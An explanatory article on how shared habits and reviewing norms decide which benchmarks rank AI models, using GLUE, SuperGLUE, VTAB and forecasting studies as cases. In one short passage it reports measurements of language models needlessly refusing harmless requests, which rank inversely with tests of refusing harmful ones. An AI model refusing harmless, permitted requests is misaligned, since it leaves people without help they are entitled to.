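# Community bias in benchmark task selection: how researchers' shared habits and interests decide which tasks rank AI models

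## How benchmarks rank AI methods

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, usually decide which of two methods is better by running both on the same test, called a benchmark, and comparing the scores. Thousands of benchmarks exist, but at any one time a field expects new work to report results on only a few, its standard benchmarks. Community bias is the influence of a field's norms, habits and interests on which benchmarks become standard. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues introduced the term in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), where they argued that a method can look superior for reasons other than its merit.

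### What a benchmark consists of

A task is something a researcher wants a program to do, such as translating a sentence or naming the object in a photograph. To turn a task into a test, researchers need a dataset of examples with known answers, a metric (the rule that converts a program's answers into a number) and a procedure that everyone follows when running the test. Some tests use a simulated environment instead of a dataset, such as the Arcade Learning Environment, where programs play old Atari video games.

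*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) clearly illustrates the parts of a benchmark, though it became too easy for language models years ago. It combines eight tasks that test how well a program understands written English. One of them, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage. For example, one question is whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product. The right answer is no, because according to the passage the Coca-Cola Company bottles it. The metric is accuracy, the percentage of questions a program answers correctly. Always giving the more common answer scores 62.3%. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 77.4%, and people hired online scored 89.0%.

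Developers train their program on 9,427 of the BoolQ examples, check and adjust it on another 3,270, and then test it on 3,245 new ones. A program that had only memorised its training answers would do badly on the test set. Wang and colleagues kept the test answers private and limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month, so that nobody could raise their score through repeated attempts. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, summarises the method in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He writes that "Anything goes on the training set", and the test set determines the ranking.

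A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on the testing procedure. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites scores of 63.7 and 48.8 reported for the same language model, Meta's LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. The whole gap came from differences in the software that ran the test. This is a good reason to include the procedure in the definition of a benchmark, though definitions often leave it out. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric, and Sebastian Ruder's *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* (2021) adds a way of combining results.

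A benchmark suite combines several benchmark tasks into a single score. SuperGLUE, for example, combines eight. Organisers post the scores on a leaderboard, a public table ranked from best to worst, and the best published score at any moment is called the state of the art, or SOTA. The best system that Wang and colleagues tested averaged 71.5 on SuperGLUE, compared with 89.8 for people. Microsoft later announced that a combination of its DeBERTa models had scored 90.3 and topped the leaderboard, according to a notice on the trade site Gilbane.

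### From several scores to one ranking

Those totals are averages of task scores. Wang and colleagues found no fair way to weight some tasks more than others, so they gave all eight equal weight. Where a task had two metrics, they averaged those first. For example, MultiRC, a reading task, has questions with several correct answers. BERT scored 70.0 on it when the metric judged each answer option separately, and 24.0 when a question counted only if BERT got its whole set of answers right, for an average of 47.0. Averaging that with BERT's other seven task scores, all between 64 and 80, gave a total of 69.0.

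The order of the models can depend on this arithmetic. Take four invented models and two tasks:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 62 | 76 |
| B | 85 | 75 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| D | 70 | 72 | 71 |

The ordinary mean gives the order B, A, C, D. The geometric mean (here, multiply the two scores and take the square root) penalises uneven scores more. It puts C ahead of A, at 74.8 to 74.7. SPEC, which has tested computer hardware since 1988, uses the geometric mean, as Ruder notes. Dehghani and colleagues list this mean among the alternatives for AI benchmarks.

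Another method is average rank, which averages each model's places across tasks and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A comes first and fourth, for an average of 2.5; B comes second and first, for 1.5; C and D tie on 3. Under this method, adding weak models can change the order of stronger ones. If two new models score 60 and 58 on task 1, and 65 and 64 on task 2, both finish at the bottom overall, but both beat A on task 2. A's places are now first and sixth, so its average becomes 3.5 and it falls behind C and D, though the scores of all three are unchanged. Hardt treats the problem as one of counting votes, for which no perfect system exists, and says that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the leaders.

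Researchers use a rank correlation to measure how far two rankings agree. The Kendall rank correlation is the number of pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs. Task 1 ranks them A, B, C, D and the mean ranks them B, A, C, D, so the two rankings differ only in the order of A and B, and the correlation is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Task 2 ranks them B, D, C, A, which matches the mean on three of the six pairs, for a correlation of 0. Tasks 1 and 2 match on only two pairs, so their correlation is −0.33.

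Identical rankings score 1 and exactly reversed ones score −1. A value of 0.6 means that the rankings agree on the order of 80% of the pairs. But two rankings can correlate well and still have different winners, as task 1 and the mean do here, and the winner is what most people look up.

Desai and colleagues used a related measure, Spearman's rank correlation, which is based on the distance between a model's places in two rankings. They compared 53 models across 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to be the opposite of rankings on tests of needlessly refusing harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42. A developer choosing between those two kinds of test would therefore also be choosing, to some extent, which models look good.

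### Where ranking by shared tasks came from

According to Hardt, benchmarks appeared in the late 1950s, faded in the 1970s and became popular in the late 1980s. Much of the push in the 1980s came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, which wanted to fund speech recognition. The field had a poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and the field had been short of money for most of the years since.

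Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research that draws on 45 interviews, credit Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, with the Common Task Framework. This framework organises research around a shared dataset, a held-out test set and automatic scoring. In 1985 Sears proposed a contest in which teams would build programs to transcribe new recordings. The team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. DARPA would see at once what its money had bought.

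Charles Wayne, another programme manager, ran the first contest in 1987. A statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the BBN system won by a wide margin. Documents from the time fit this account. In the foreword to the proceedings of DARPA's March 1987 speech workshop, Sears puts performance evaluation and the need for databases on the agenda. Notes at the Linguistic Data Consortium, an archive of language data, date the first benchmark test to the same month and list four more by October 1989. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, did the scoring. According to *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, it has developed test protocols and reference test sets for speech research since 1987.

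The linguist Mark Liberman wrote in an abstract for a 2011 meeting of the AAAS, the American science association, that the scheme began as a guard against fraud. He also praised it for speeding up communication between researchers, a defence that has its critics. DARPA picked the tasks as well, so a team could argue that transcription was a poor measure of progress, but it could not win the grant by doing well at something else.

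After speech, contests spread to text, document search and images, and conferences began to run them without DARPA or NIST. For the best known, ImageNet, academics paid online workers to label the objects in 1.3 million photographs, far more than any academic group had labelled before. In its 2012 competition, a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. Its design was more than twenty years old, but its builders had many more labelled images and could train a larger network on graphics cards. Research on neural networks grew rapidly the following year. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks went from a tool for funding decisions to the dominant way of evaluating methods, and researchers now have to show that a new method beats the state of the art to justify it.

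### The life of a benchmark

Few benchmarks keep their standing for long. Dehghani and colleagues divide a benchmark's life into five stages, beginning with inception. Some benchmarks start as a by-product, when researchers with a new method publish the data they tried it on. Others, such as GLUE, the forerunner of SuperGLUE, start as an open challenge. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built GLUE from nine existing English-language tasks, including some with little training data to favour models that carry knowledge from one task to another.

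After that, a benchmark either becomes widely used or fades. Dehghani and colleagues compare the process to a post going viral, since early citations bring later ones. An awkward metric or a crowded subject can keep a new benchmark from spreading, while an influential paper can make an obscure one popular. For example, one test checks whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are". It became popular after researchers used it to show that recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, captured sentence structure better than Transformers, the design behind today's language models.

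In a benchmark's active stage, many groups compete on it and a new best result attracts publicity. The Long Range Arena was in this stage in 2021, when researchers used its six tasks to compare versions of the Transformer that handle long inputs efficiently.

A benchmark reaches maturity when the community considers its task solved, or when nobody can make meaningful progress on it. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the early 1990s, matured long ago. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* reports that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it. Scores this close to 100% no longer separate the best models, which researchers call saturation. Some people still compete over hundredths of a percent.

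The last stage is renewal, in which the original team or someone else releases a harder version. GLUE needed one within about fifteen months. By early July 2019 its top score was 88.4, above the 87.1 of human non-experts, and SuperGLUE replaced it. Wang and colleagues kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and received about 30 proposals after a public call for others. They kept six of these, rejecting tasks with unsuitable licences or complicated formats, tasks that people found too hard without long training, and tasks on which BERT already did too well.

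Across the field a similar winnowing goes on, mostly with no committee in charge. Batzner and colleagues have gathered published test results from leaderboards, papers and software logs. By May 2026 their collection covered 2,273 different benchmarks, and the 25 most reported supplied barely a quarter of all the results, which leaves a long tail of tests that few people run. (The collection depends on what testers make public, so the true shares may differ.)

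The companies with the strongest models overlap more in their choices. Desai and colleagues checked which of their 56 benchmarks developers had reported with new models, and seven of the ten releases they list between August 2025 and March 2026 included MMLU. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) drew part of its list of tests to audit from five release reports, keeping every benchmark that at least two of them cited. No law or contract requires developers to report MMLU, or required anyone to report GLUE before it, yet researchers use only a few of the thousands of tasks that could rank AI methods.

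## What community bias is, and the argument built on it

Someone with a new language model could in principle test it on any existing benchmark or write a new one. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this freedom is mostly theoretical, because other researchers decide which results count. A reviewer may object that a paper omits a certain dataset or falls short of the best published score on another. After a few such reviews, researchers settle on benchmarks that are unlikely to draw objections.

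Readers of published papers make similar judgements, treating a record on one task as far more impressive than a record on another, and they seldom explain why. According to Dehghani and colleagues, a benchmark's standing does not necessarily depend on the quality of its test examples or its metric, or even on what it measures. Reviewers may ask for results on a popular benchmark whether or not it suits the method, which makes a faulty benchmark hard to replace.

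Dehghani and colleagues give the example of SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A program has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers later found that a program could often guess the answer from the second sentence alone, so a good score did not prove that it had compared the two. (Dehghani and colleagues mistakenly write that the first sentence gives the answer away. Wang and colleagues tested their own GLUE examples for the flaw using only the second sentences for this reason.) Meanwhile, people working on this problem regarded SNLI as close to compulsory.

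Dehghani and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the process directly. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), which covers safety tests for language models, faces the same difficulty. Because no central record lists which benchmarks people use, it relies on citations and on GitHub stars, which are public bookmarks for code. Even a complete record would not show why researchers chose those benchmarks, though papers sometimes give a reason. *NeoBERT* (2025), which presents an updated version of BERT, reports results on GLUE while noting that "the community has long recognized its limitations". It does so because of GLUE's "widespread adoption" and the need to compare the new model with older ones.

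### Why a shared choice can strengthen the lottery

If researchers drew their tasks at random, some methods would win by luck. Dehghani and colleagues claim that the community's influence makes luck matter more, although one might expect experts to choose better tasks than a random draw would. They argue that a benchmark's designers can only propose tasks, while the community endorses and enforces them. They even see some merit in the view that the community is solely responsible for the bias.

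They explain this through reviewing habits, but a probability example makes it clearer. Suppose method A beats method B on 60% of the tasks a field could reasonably use. A single random task then puts B ahead 40% of the time. If nine research groups each pick a task independently and the field goes with the majority, B comes out ahead about 27% of the time. With 101 groups, the figure is about 2%. But if every group copies the first group's task, B's chance of coming out ahead stays at 40% however many papers appear. The papers' agreement looks like strong evidence, but it all comes from one randomly chosen task.

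This result depends on the first choice being no better than chance. If the first group had picked a task with a 95% chance of putting A ahead, copying that choice would mislead the field only 5% of the time, much less often than nine independent guesses would. So whether community influence strengthens the lottery depends on how well communities choose tasks.

Dehghani and colleagues worry mainly about the effect on new ideas. A completely new approach will at first struggle against established models that many people have carefully tuned, so a field that insists on competitive scores will tend to get small improvements to existing approaches.

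### Community bias and its neighbours

*The Benchmark Lottery* describes four problems, which Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, a comparison of AI benchmarks with IQ tests, list side by side. Community bias is one of them. People also use "bias" for a fifth problem, the unequal treatment of social groups in a dataset. An invented example separates all five. A team publishes a face-recognition program that has the top scores on two standard datasets, and the following facts are all true:

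| Fact | Problem |
|---|---|
| On five other reasonable datasets, the program would finish fourth on average. | Task selection bias |
| The team used these two datasets because reviewers had rejected an earlier paper without them. | Community bias |
| The program relies on tuning tricks that earlier entrants worked out for these datasets, and rival designs cannot use them. | Statefulness |
| The team also tried a third dataset, did badly and left it out. | Cherry-picking |
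| Most of the photographs show light-skinned men, so the scores say little about anyone else. | Social bias in the dataset |

Any of these can occur without the others. Balancing the photographs would remove the social bias, but reviewers could still demand the same two datasets. A researcher who picked tasks at random would avoid community bias, but the ranking would still depend on which tasks were picked. Dehghani and colleagues do not fully separate these ideas. In their introduction, task selection bias means the fit between the community's tasks and the successful methods, which already involves the community. Later they use the term more narrowly, for the sensitivity of rankings to the choice of tasks, which distinguishes it from community bias.

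Community bias and cherry-picking tend to trade off against each other. When everyone expects results on certain datasets, readers notice if one is missing. Research on recommender systems, programs that suggest films or products, has no such expectations. Researchers use different metrics and split the same data into training and test sets differently, and in one case that Dehghani and colleagues cite, changing the metric reversed the ranking of the methods. They call this kind of cherry-picking "rigging the lottery", though they allow that researchers may do it without realising.

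### The GLUE case

Dehghani and colleagues' main example of community bias is GLUE. They manually checked papers with more than 500 citations that proposed ways to improve pretrained language models, which learn from a large body of general text before training on a particular task. All of these papers reported results on GLUE. The researchers conclude that a new model has to do very well on GLUE to be accepted.

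Their check doesn't quite establish that leaving out GLUE hurts a paper. They do not say how many papers they looked at, and a paper with 500 citations has already succeeded. They would also have needed papers that left GLUE out, including rejected ones. Researchers may have included GLUE in the successful papers simply to compare their models with others, as in the case of NeoBERT.

They also say that seven of GLUE's eight tasks are matching tasks, which require a model to relate two or more texts. But Wang and colleagues list nine tasks. Two involve a single sentence. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in SST-2, whether a line from a film review is positive. The other seven, or 78%, involve two texts, such as a pair of questions from the website Quora that the model must judge to be equivalent or not. Many papers leave out WNLI, a two-text task, which makes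 it six of eight, or 75%. Seven out of eight probably combines the seven from the full list with the eight from the shorter one. The mistake matters little, since about three-quarters of the tasks compare two texts on either count.

WNLI, the missing task, is arguably a better example of community bias than the one Dehghani and colleagues chose. It tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to, using sentences that experts wrote so that simple word statistics would not help. Always giving the more common answer scores 65.1%. According to *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), no system on the GLUE leaderboard had beaten that by May 2019, while people did better on WNLI than on most of the other tasks. Several papers explained their poor scores by saying that the task must be broken. *BERT* (2018) left out "the problematic WNLI set", and *Mask More and Mask Later* (2022) followed its example,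 adding that the standard training method could not beat the 65.1% baseline. WNLI did have flaws. It had only 634 training examples, and because of a quirk in the data, a program that memorised them would get some of the practice questions wrong. But *Human vs. Muppet* treats the low scores as evidence of a weakness in the models.

The large share of two-text tasks matters because it suits Transformers. A Transformer uses attention, which lets it weigh every other word in the input as it processes each word. If the input contains two sentences, the model can directly compare each word of one with each word of the other, which is called cross-attention. A convolutional network instead combines each word with its near neighbours through a small sliding window. If it processes the two sentences separately, it cannot compare them word by word.

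A GLUE score therefore combines a model's skill at representing text with the advantage of processing both texts at once. Dehghani and colleagues point out that this advantage is often unusable in practice. With a million documents and a thousand queries, a search engine would have to run a cross-attention model on a billion pairs. Processing each text separately would take about a million runs, followed by quick comparisons of the results.

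Wang and colleagues deliberately designed GLUE to allow cross-attention. An earlier suite, SentEval, tested only programs that turn each sentence into its own list of numbers, and they wanted GLUE to be open to methods that had already helped with translation and question answering. In their first experiments, adding attention to a recurrent network raised the average score from 64.2 to 65.6 when one network learned all the tasks, but left it at 63.9 when they trained a separate network for each task. They also chose datasets that the field had already "implicitly agreed upon" as challenging and interesting, so community influence had begun before GLUE existed.

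Dehghani and colleagues suggest that if GLUE had contained other, equally plausible tasks, researchers might have developed alternatives to Transformers, such as pretrained convolutional networks. Their evidence comes from *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021), which has three authors in common with their own paper. Tay and colleagues gave the same pretraining to convolutional networks and a Transformer of about the same size. They then compared them on seven tasks that each use a single text as input, such as spotting toxic comments or sorting news, and the convolutional networks did better on six.

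Some of those wins were tiny, such as 0.11 percentage points on SST-2 (two sentences out of 1,800) and three questions out of 500 on a question-sorting task. The researchers also compared three kinds of convolutional network with one Transformer and counted a win if any of the three beat it. The convolutional networks' lead on one of the toxic-comment datasets is much more convincing, at 93.8% to 91.5% on more than 230,000 examples.

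The Transformer did much better on tasks with two texts. One of these was MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI that draws on more kinds of text and is part of GLUE. The Transformer scored about 84% on it, and the convolutional networks scored about 75%. Adding a single layer of cross-attention raised the convolutional networks' score to about 83%, which shows that the gap came from cross-attention and not from a general weakness in those networks.

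It is less clear that the seven tasks would have made an equally good benchmark. Wang and colleagues had criticised SentEval for containing too many tasks close to sentiment analysis, and rejected TREC question classification because models had nearly solved it. Three of the seven are sentiment tasks, and one is a version of TREC with 46 categories. GLUE's designers therefore had reasons besides habit to leave out some of the tasks that suit convolutional networks, since those tasks might have made the benchmark a worse measure.

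Later work weakened the idea that GLUE shut out other designs. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining Without Attention*, built BiGS, a model that uses no attention. It passes information along the text with fixed weights that do not depend on the words. With the same amount of pretraining, BiGS and BERT had the same average on eight GLUE tasks. But the average conceals a pattern. In the shortest training run, BERT was slightly ahead on all six two-text tasks, and BiGS was ahead on both single-sentence tasks:

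| Tasks | BERT | BiGS |
|---|---|---|
| Six two-text tasks | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| Two single-sentence tasks | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| Average of all eight | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Average if the two groups count equally | 80.6 | 81.5 |

If each group had been weighted equally, BiGS would have led by about one point. In a longer run, BiGS again won both single-sentence tasks, and BERT won four of the other six. GLUE's mix of tasks therefore put BiGS at a slight disadvantage. BERT's four-year head start may have mattered more, and we can't tell from the scores whether researchers would have used those years differently with another benchmark.

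### The argument in four premises

Community bias is part of a larger argument that runs through *The Benchmark Lottery*. Dehghani and colleagues do not number its premises, but there are four:

1. The ranking of methods depends on the tasks.
2. Habit and interest, and not measurement quality alone, settle which tasks a field uses.
3. Standard tasks steer effort towards the methods that suit them.
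4. A method's standing is therefore partly an effect of selection.

The last of these is the conclusion, and the word "partly" makes it easy to support. If rankings depend on tasks at all, then any choice of tasks, even a wise one, affects a method's standing. Dehghani and colleagues give evidence of this dependence by re-ranking models on different subsets of popular suites. The more important question is how much the rankings change.

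The claim about habit and interest is what makes the argument a criticism, because nobody would object to a ranking that depended on well-chosen tasks. There are good examples of habit. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes RealToxicityPrompts, a test of how often language models produce hateful or toxic text. It relies on an automatic scoring service, the Perspective API, and became the accepted standard in spite of many known flaws. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite an argument by Raji and colleagues that the choice of tasks in suites like SuperGLUE was largely a matter of convenience, meaning whatever was available and came to mind. (That seems a little unfair to SuperGLUE, whose designers put out a public call and rejected most of the proposals.)

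Self-interest is harder to document than habit. A company might favour tests on which its own models do well, and a reviewer might favour tests that suit their own research, but a results table looks the same whatever the motive. The GLUE case is evidence of a shared habit, but not direct evidence of anyone's self-interest.

If the steering claim is true, a poor benchmark can do more damage than misranking methods. Researchers could correct the ranking by running all the methods again on better tasks. But if the benchmark had also attracted years of work to the methods that suited it, those methods would probably win the new comparison too, because the work would have made them better. Dehghani and colleagues ask how much progress the same time, computing power and talent would have brought to a different class of models, which nobody can test.

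The history of machine translation offers some indirect evidence. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, point out that researchers had tried neural translation by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until about 2014. They argue that established methods inherit years of tuning, training recipes and software, which a new method must largely rebuild before anyone will consider it comparable. They accept that benchmarks eventually vindicated neural translation. The earlier scores may simply have been right, because early neural systems lacked the data and computing power to translate well.

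Popular methods can also shape benchmarks. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that when a type of model becomes popular, the field starts to evaluate all models under the conditions that suit it. One type of model may do better with little data and another with a lot, so the amount of data in a test can decide which ranks higher. Neural networks usually need a lot. In Dotan and Milli's account, the success of neural networks on ImageNet in 2012 led researchers to favour tests with plentiful data and computing power, which in turn favoured neural networks.

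That makes it hard to say which came first in a given case. GLUE appeared in April 2018, six months before BERT, so BERT's popularity cannot explain GLUE's tasks. But attention had already succeeded in translation, and Wang and colleagues cited that success as a reason for GLUE's design.

### When is a convention a bias?

Calling a choice of tasks biased implies a standard that it departs from. In the abstract of their paper, Dehghani and colleagues contrast success on benchmarks with "fundamental algorithmic superiority", as if one method could be better than another without being better at anything in particular. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that no neutral set of tasks exists. The number of possible tasks is enormous, and choosing a few means deciding which abilities are worth having. HELM, for example, includes a test of detecting toxic text, while the earlier suites GLUE and SuperGLUE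 do not. Dehghani and colleagues come close to this view later in their paper, when they write that the appropriate model depends on the context. It makes more sense to judge a community's usual choice of tasks against a stated purpose.

If a whole field agrees on an excellent benchmark, its norms influence the choice of tasks. That is community bias on the plain definition, yet nothing seems to have gone wrong. Researchers whose work the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has summarised call some concentration on one dataset "necessary and healthy", because without it, scores would not measure progress on a task.

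Even a good test suits only some purposes. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, for a score to predict a model's performance on new examples of the same kind, the test data must be independent of the model, randomly sampled from the problem, and large enough. Claims about wider abilities need further assumptions, so a very good test of classifying photographs could still mislead a hospital that wanted to classify X-rays. The field's reasons for using a test also matter, because if researchers would have kept to a bad test just as firmly, they agreed on a good one by luck.

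If everyone picked tasks at random, community bias would disappear, but comparing methods would become much harder. Something similar has happened in research on geospatial foundation models, which learn from satellite images and other data about the Earth's surface. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that nobody can rank the models across the whole literature. It counted 401 different benchmarks in 152 papers. The three most popular made up only 10.6% of all evaluations, and 35% of the papers used none of the ten most popular.

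These researchers choose their benchmarks rather than drawing them at random, so they could also cherry-pick. But even random choice would not help here. In the earlier calculation, luck averaged out because every group tested both methods on its chosen task. When one paper tests method A on one dataset and another tests method B on a different one, there is no comparison to average.

In a third case, two communities rank the same models on different tasks and get different winners. For example, one community might build search engines and care about processing each text separately, while the other studies how sentences relate and allows cross-attention. Both rankings may be right for their purposes, but it is a mistake to assume that the winner of one is the better model for the other purpose, or the better model in general. GLUE's full name, General Language Understanding Evaluation, can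 encourage that mistake.

Communities can also disagree without noticing, because the way a benchmark was built limits what its ranking describes. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) examines benchmarks whose makers used existing models to filter the questions. The makers of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU, removed questions that enough models in a panel answered correctly. Half of the panel's votes came from one family, Meta's Llama 2. The order of models changed more on the surviving MMLU questions than on random selections or selections of similar difficulty. Most of the changes were among models doing little better than guessing and within the Llama 2 family. The concentration of votes also put other Llama 2 models at a modest disadvantage. The effect was limited, with no firm evidence of reversals between the panel's models and unrelated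 ones. Still, a developer who wanted to know which model did best on ordinary MMLU questions would be using a ranking that measures something slightly different.

It seems reasonable to call a convention a bias when it produces a ranking systematically different from the one its stated purpose would require, and the field keeps it for reasons unrelated to that purpose. NeoBERT's use of GLUE in 2025 largely falls outside this definition, because the stated aim was comparison with older models, which had GLUE scores. The habit of dropping WNLI is harder to defend. If the purpose was to measure language understanding, it was odd to leave out a task that people did well and models did badly.

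## How far rankings depend on the choice of tasks

The first premise of the argument, that the ranking of methods depends on the tasks, is the easiest to test. Anyone with a table of scores can leave out some tasks and rank the models again. Take three invented models and four tasks:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 90 | 50 | 70.0 |
| B | 78 | 66 | 85 | 58 | 71.75 |
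| C | 70 | 72 | 84 | 57 | 70.75 |

Model B has the best average across all four tasks. On tasks 1 and 3 alone, A would lead with an average of 85 to B's 81.5. On tasks 2 and 4 alone, C would lead with 64.5 to B's 62. The four tasks can form 15 different suites, from single tasks up to the full set. B ranks first in seven of these, and A and C rank first in four each.

The example is designed to have an unstable ranking. The three averages are within two points of each other, while the gaps on single tasks are as large as 12 points. Some real benchmarks resemble it much more closely than others.

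### Re-ranking four suites in 2021

Dehghani and colleagues tested how rankings change with the choice of tasks in four existing benchmark suites. For SuperGLUE, they used the scores of about 55 language models, most of them variations on the Transformer. They ranked the models by average score on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks from the suite's eight. Six models came first at least once. The order of the top three or top five varied even more, with nearly 60 different orders across the 70 sets.

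The researchers also ranked ten of the designs on a sample of task combinations. The Switch Transformer ranked first on the full suite but fourth when only BoolQ and one other task counted. The Universal Transformer ranked fifth on the full suite but first on WSC, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) tests how well image models adapt to a new task after seeing a few examples. Its 19 tasks include ordinary photographs, specialised images such as satellite pictures and medical scans, and structured images such as computer-generated scenes in which a model might have to count objects or judge a distance. Dehghani and colleagues ranked 32 models on these tasks and found a different winner for each of the three kinds of image. Twelve models came first on at least one task, and 20 came first on at least one of the 171 possible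 pairs of tasks.

In the Long Range Arena, seven of the eleven models led on at least one of the 26 task combinations that Dehghani and colleagues list. (They describe the suite as having six tasks but give results for five.) BigBird, the overall winner, did not come first on any single task.

The last suite, RL Unplugged, covers offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from records of earlier play and cannot try actions itself. Dehghani and colleagues compared seven methods on 46 Atari games and nine simulated control tasks. On Atari, even switching from the mean to the median changed the ranking. Programs can score orders of magnitude higher than people on a few games, such as Atlantis, and these games dominate the mean, so many researchers now report the median.

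For three of the suites, Dehghani and colleagues report how well the ranking on a single task matched the ranking on the whole suite:

| Suite | Models | Tasks | Average Kendall correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | about 55 | 8 | 0.65 | 82% |
| VTAB | 32 | 19 | 0.60 | 80% |
| RL Unplugged, control | 7 | 9 | 0.54 | 77% |
| RL Unplugged, Atari | 7 | 46 | 0.49 | 75% |

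Seven methods make 21 pairs, and an average Atari game put about five of those pairs in the opposite order from the full suite. Some VTAB tasks had negative correlations, meaning they reversed more pairs than they kept.

### Near-duplicates and noise

These results are less dramatic than they look because some of the models were close variants of each other. Many of the SuperGLUE models differed only in details, such as the activation function (a small formula inside the network) or the method for setting the starting weights. VTAB's 32 models included the same network in two sizes, or trained on two different sets of images. When close variants swap places, the number of distinct winners goes up, but someone who picked the wrong one would lose very little performance.

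Counting distinct orders has the same weakness. Five models can finish in 120 different orders, so the same five could fill the top places in all 70 SuperGLUE rankings and still appear in 60 different orders. The count also treats a swap between models a tenth of a point apart the same as a swap between models ten points apart.

Noise can also change rankings. A model trained twice with different random seeds will get two slightly different scores, and a small test set adds more error. Dehghani and colleagues knew this, and chose offline reinforcement learning because its results are steadier than those of ordinary reinforcement learning, where changing the random seed alone can change a result a lot. But they did not measure how often rankings would change if the tasks stayed the same and only the random seed or the sample of questions changed. Without that baseline, we can't tell how many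 of the changes in ranking come from the choice of tasks.

However, they compared each task with an overall score that included it. On SuperGLUE, that score is an average of eight tasks, so the correlations are a little higher than they would be with the other seven tasks alone.

In an appendix, Dehghani and colleagues also report evidence that rankings don't depend only on the choice of tasks. Three of the ten designs they followed never reached the top five on any combination of tasks in their sample, and they conclude that suites do "pretty well" at filtering out designs that are poor at most tasks. Their main result also supports this, since roughly nine in ten of the SuperGLUE models never came first, whichever four tasks counted.

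### Forecasting methods and leaderboards

*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 methods of predicting future values, such as next month's sales, from past ones. Some were classical statistical formulas and others were neural networks. The study ranked the methods by percentage error on different subsets of 13 datasets. Papers in this field typically use three to six datasets. With four, six of the 13 methods (46%) could rank first on some choice of datasets, and ten (77%) could rank in the top three.

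There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, and a method counts towards the 46% if it wins in just one of these selections. The figure therefore measures how many methods an author could make look best by choosing datasets deliberately. An author who chose datasets blindly would name the wrong method as best less often. In a result closer to everyday practice, the same study found that going from three datasets to six cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%. The recent neural networks were also more sensitive to the choice of datasets than the classical methods were.

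*There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato et al., 2026; earlier version February 2025) examined the newest neural networks in more detail, testing eight models on 14 datasets and training about 5,000 networks to find good settings. Small changes to the experimental setup or the metric undid the impression that each new model improved on the last. Rankings in this field therefore depend on the amount of tuning as well as the choice of datasets.

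*Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) applied three simple tests to the top models on ten public leaderboards. The invented table at the start of this section, where B beats A by 1.75 points on average, can illustrate these tests.

- **Win rate.** The winner should be ahead on more than 60% of the tasks. B is ahead of A on two of four, so it fails.
- **Effect size.** The average gap should be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the gap across tasks, which measures how much the gap varies. Here that is 1.75 divided by 6.24, or 0.28, so B passes.
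- **Breakdown point.** It should take the removal of more than a fifth of the tasks to reverse the order. Dropping task 4 is enough to put A ahead, but that is a quarter of the tasks, so B just passes.

Across all ten leaderboards, the winner failed at least one test in slightly more than half of the comparisons. This failure rate was lowest for language models on MMLU, at 39%, and highest for forecasting, at 75%. The forecasting rate fell to 62% when Oh kept the same models and datasets but replaced squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, with absolute error.

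A comparison that fails any one of the three tests counts as a failure, so the overall failure rates are higher than the rates for each test. On MMLU, 35% of the comparisons failed the breakdown test, which removes the tasks that help the winner most and is much harsher than removing tasks at random. Still, Oh found that failures on MMLU were most common among the top ten models, where the leader beat the runner-up by only 0.08%.

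### Near-ties inside one benchmark

Benchmark makers choose the questions as well as the subject, and different questions could also change the ranking. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested this with five language benchmarks and hundreds of publicly shared models from five families, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

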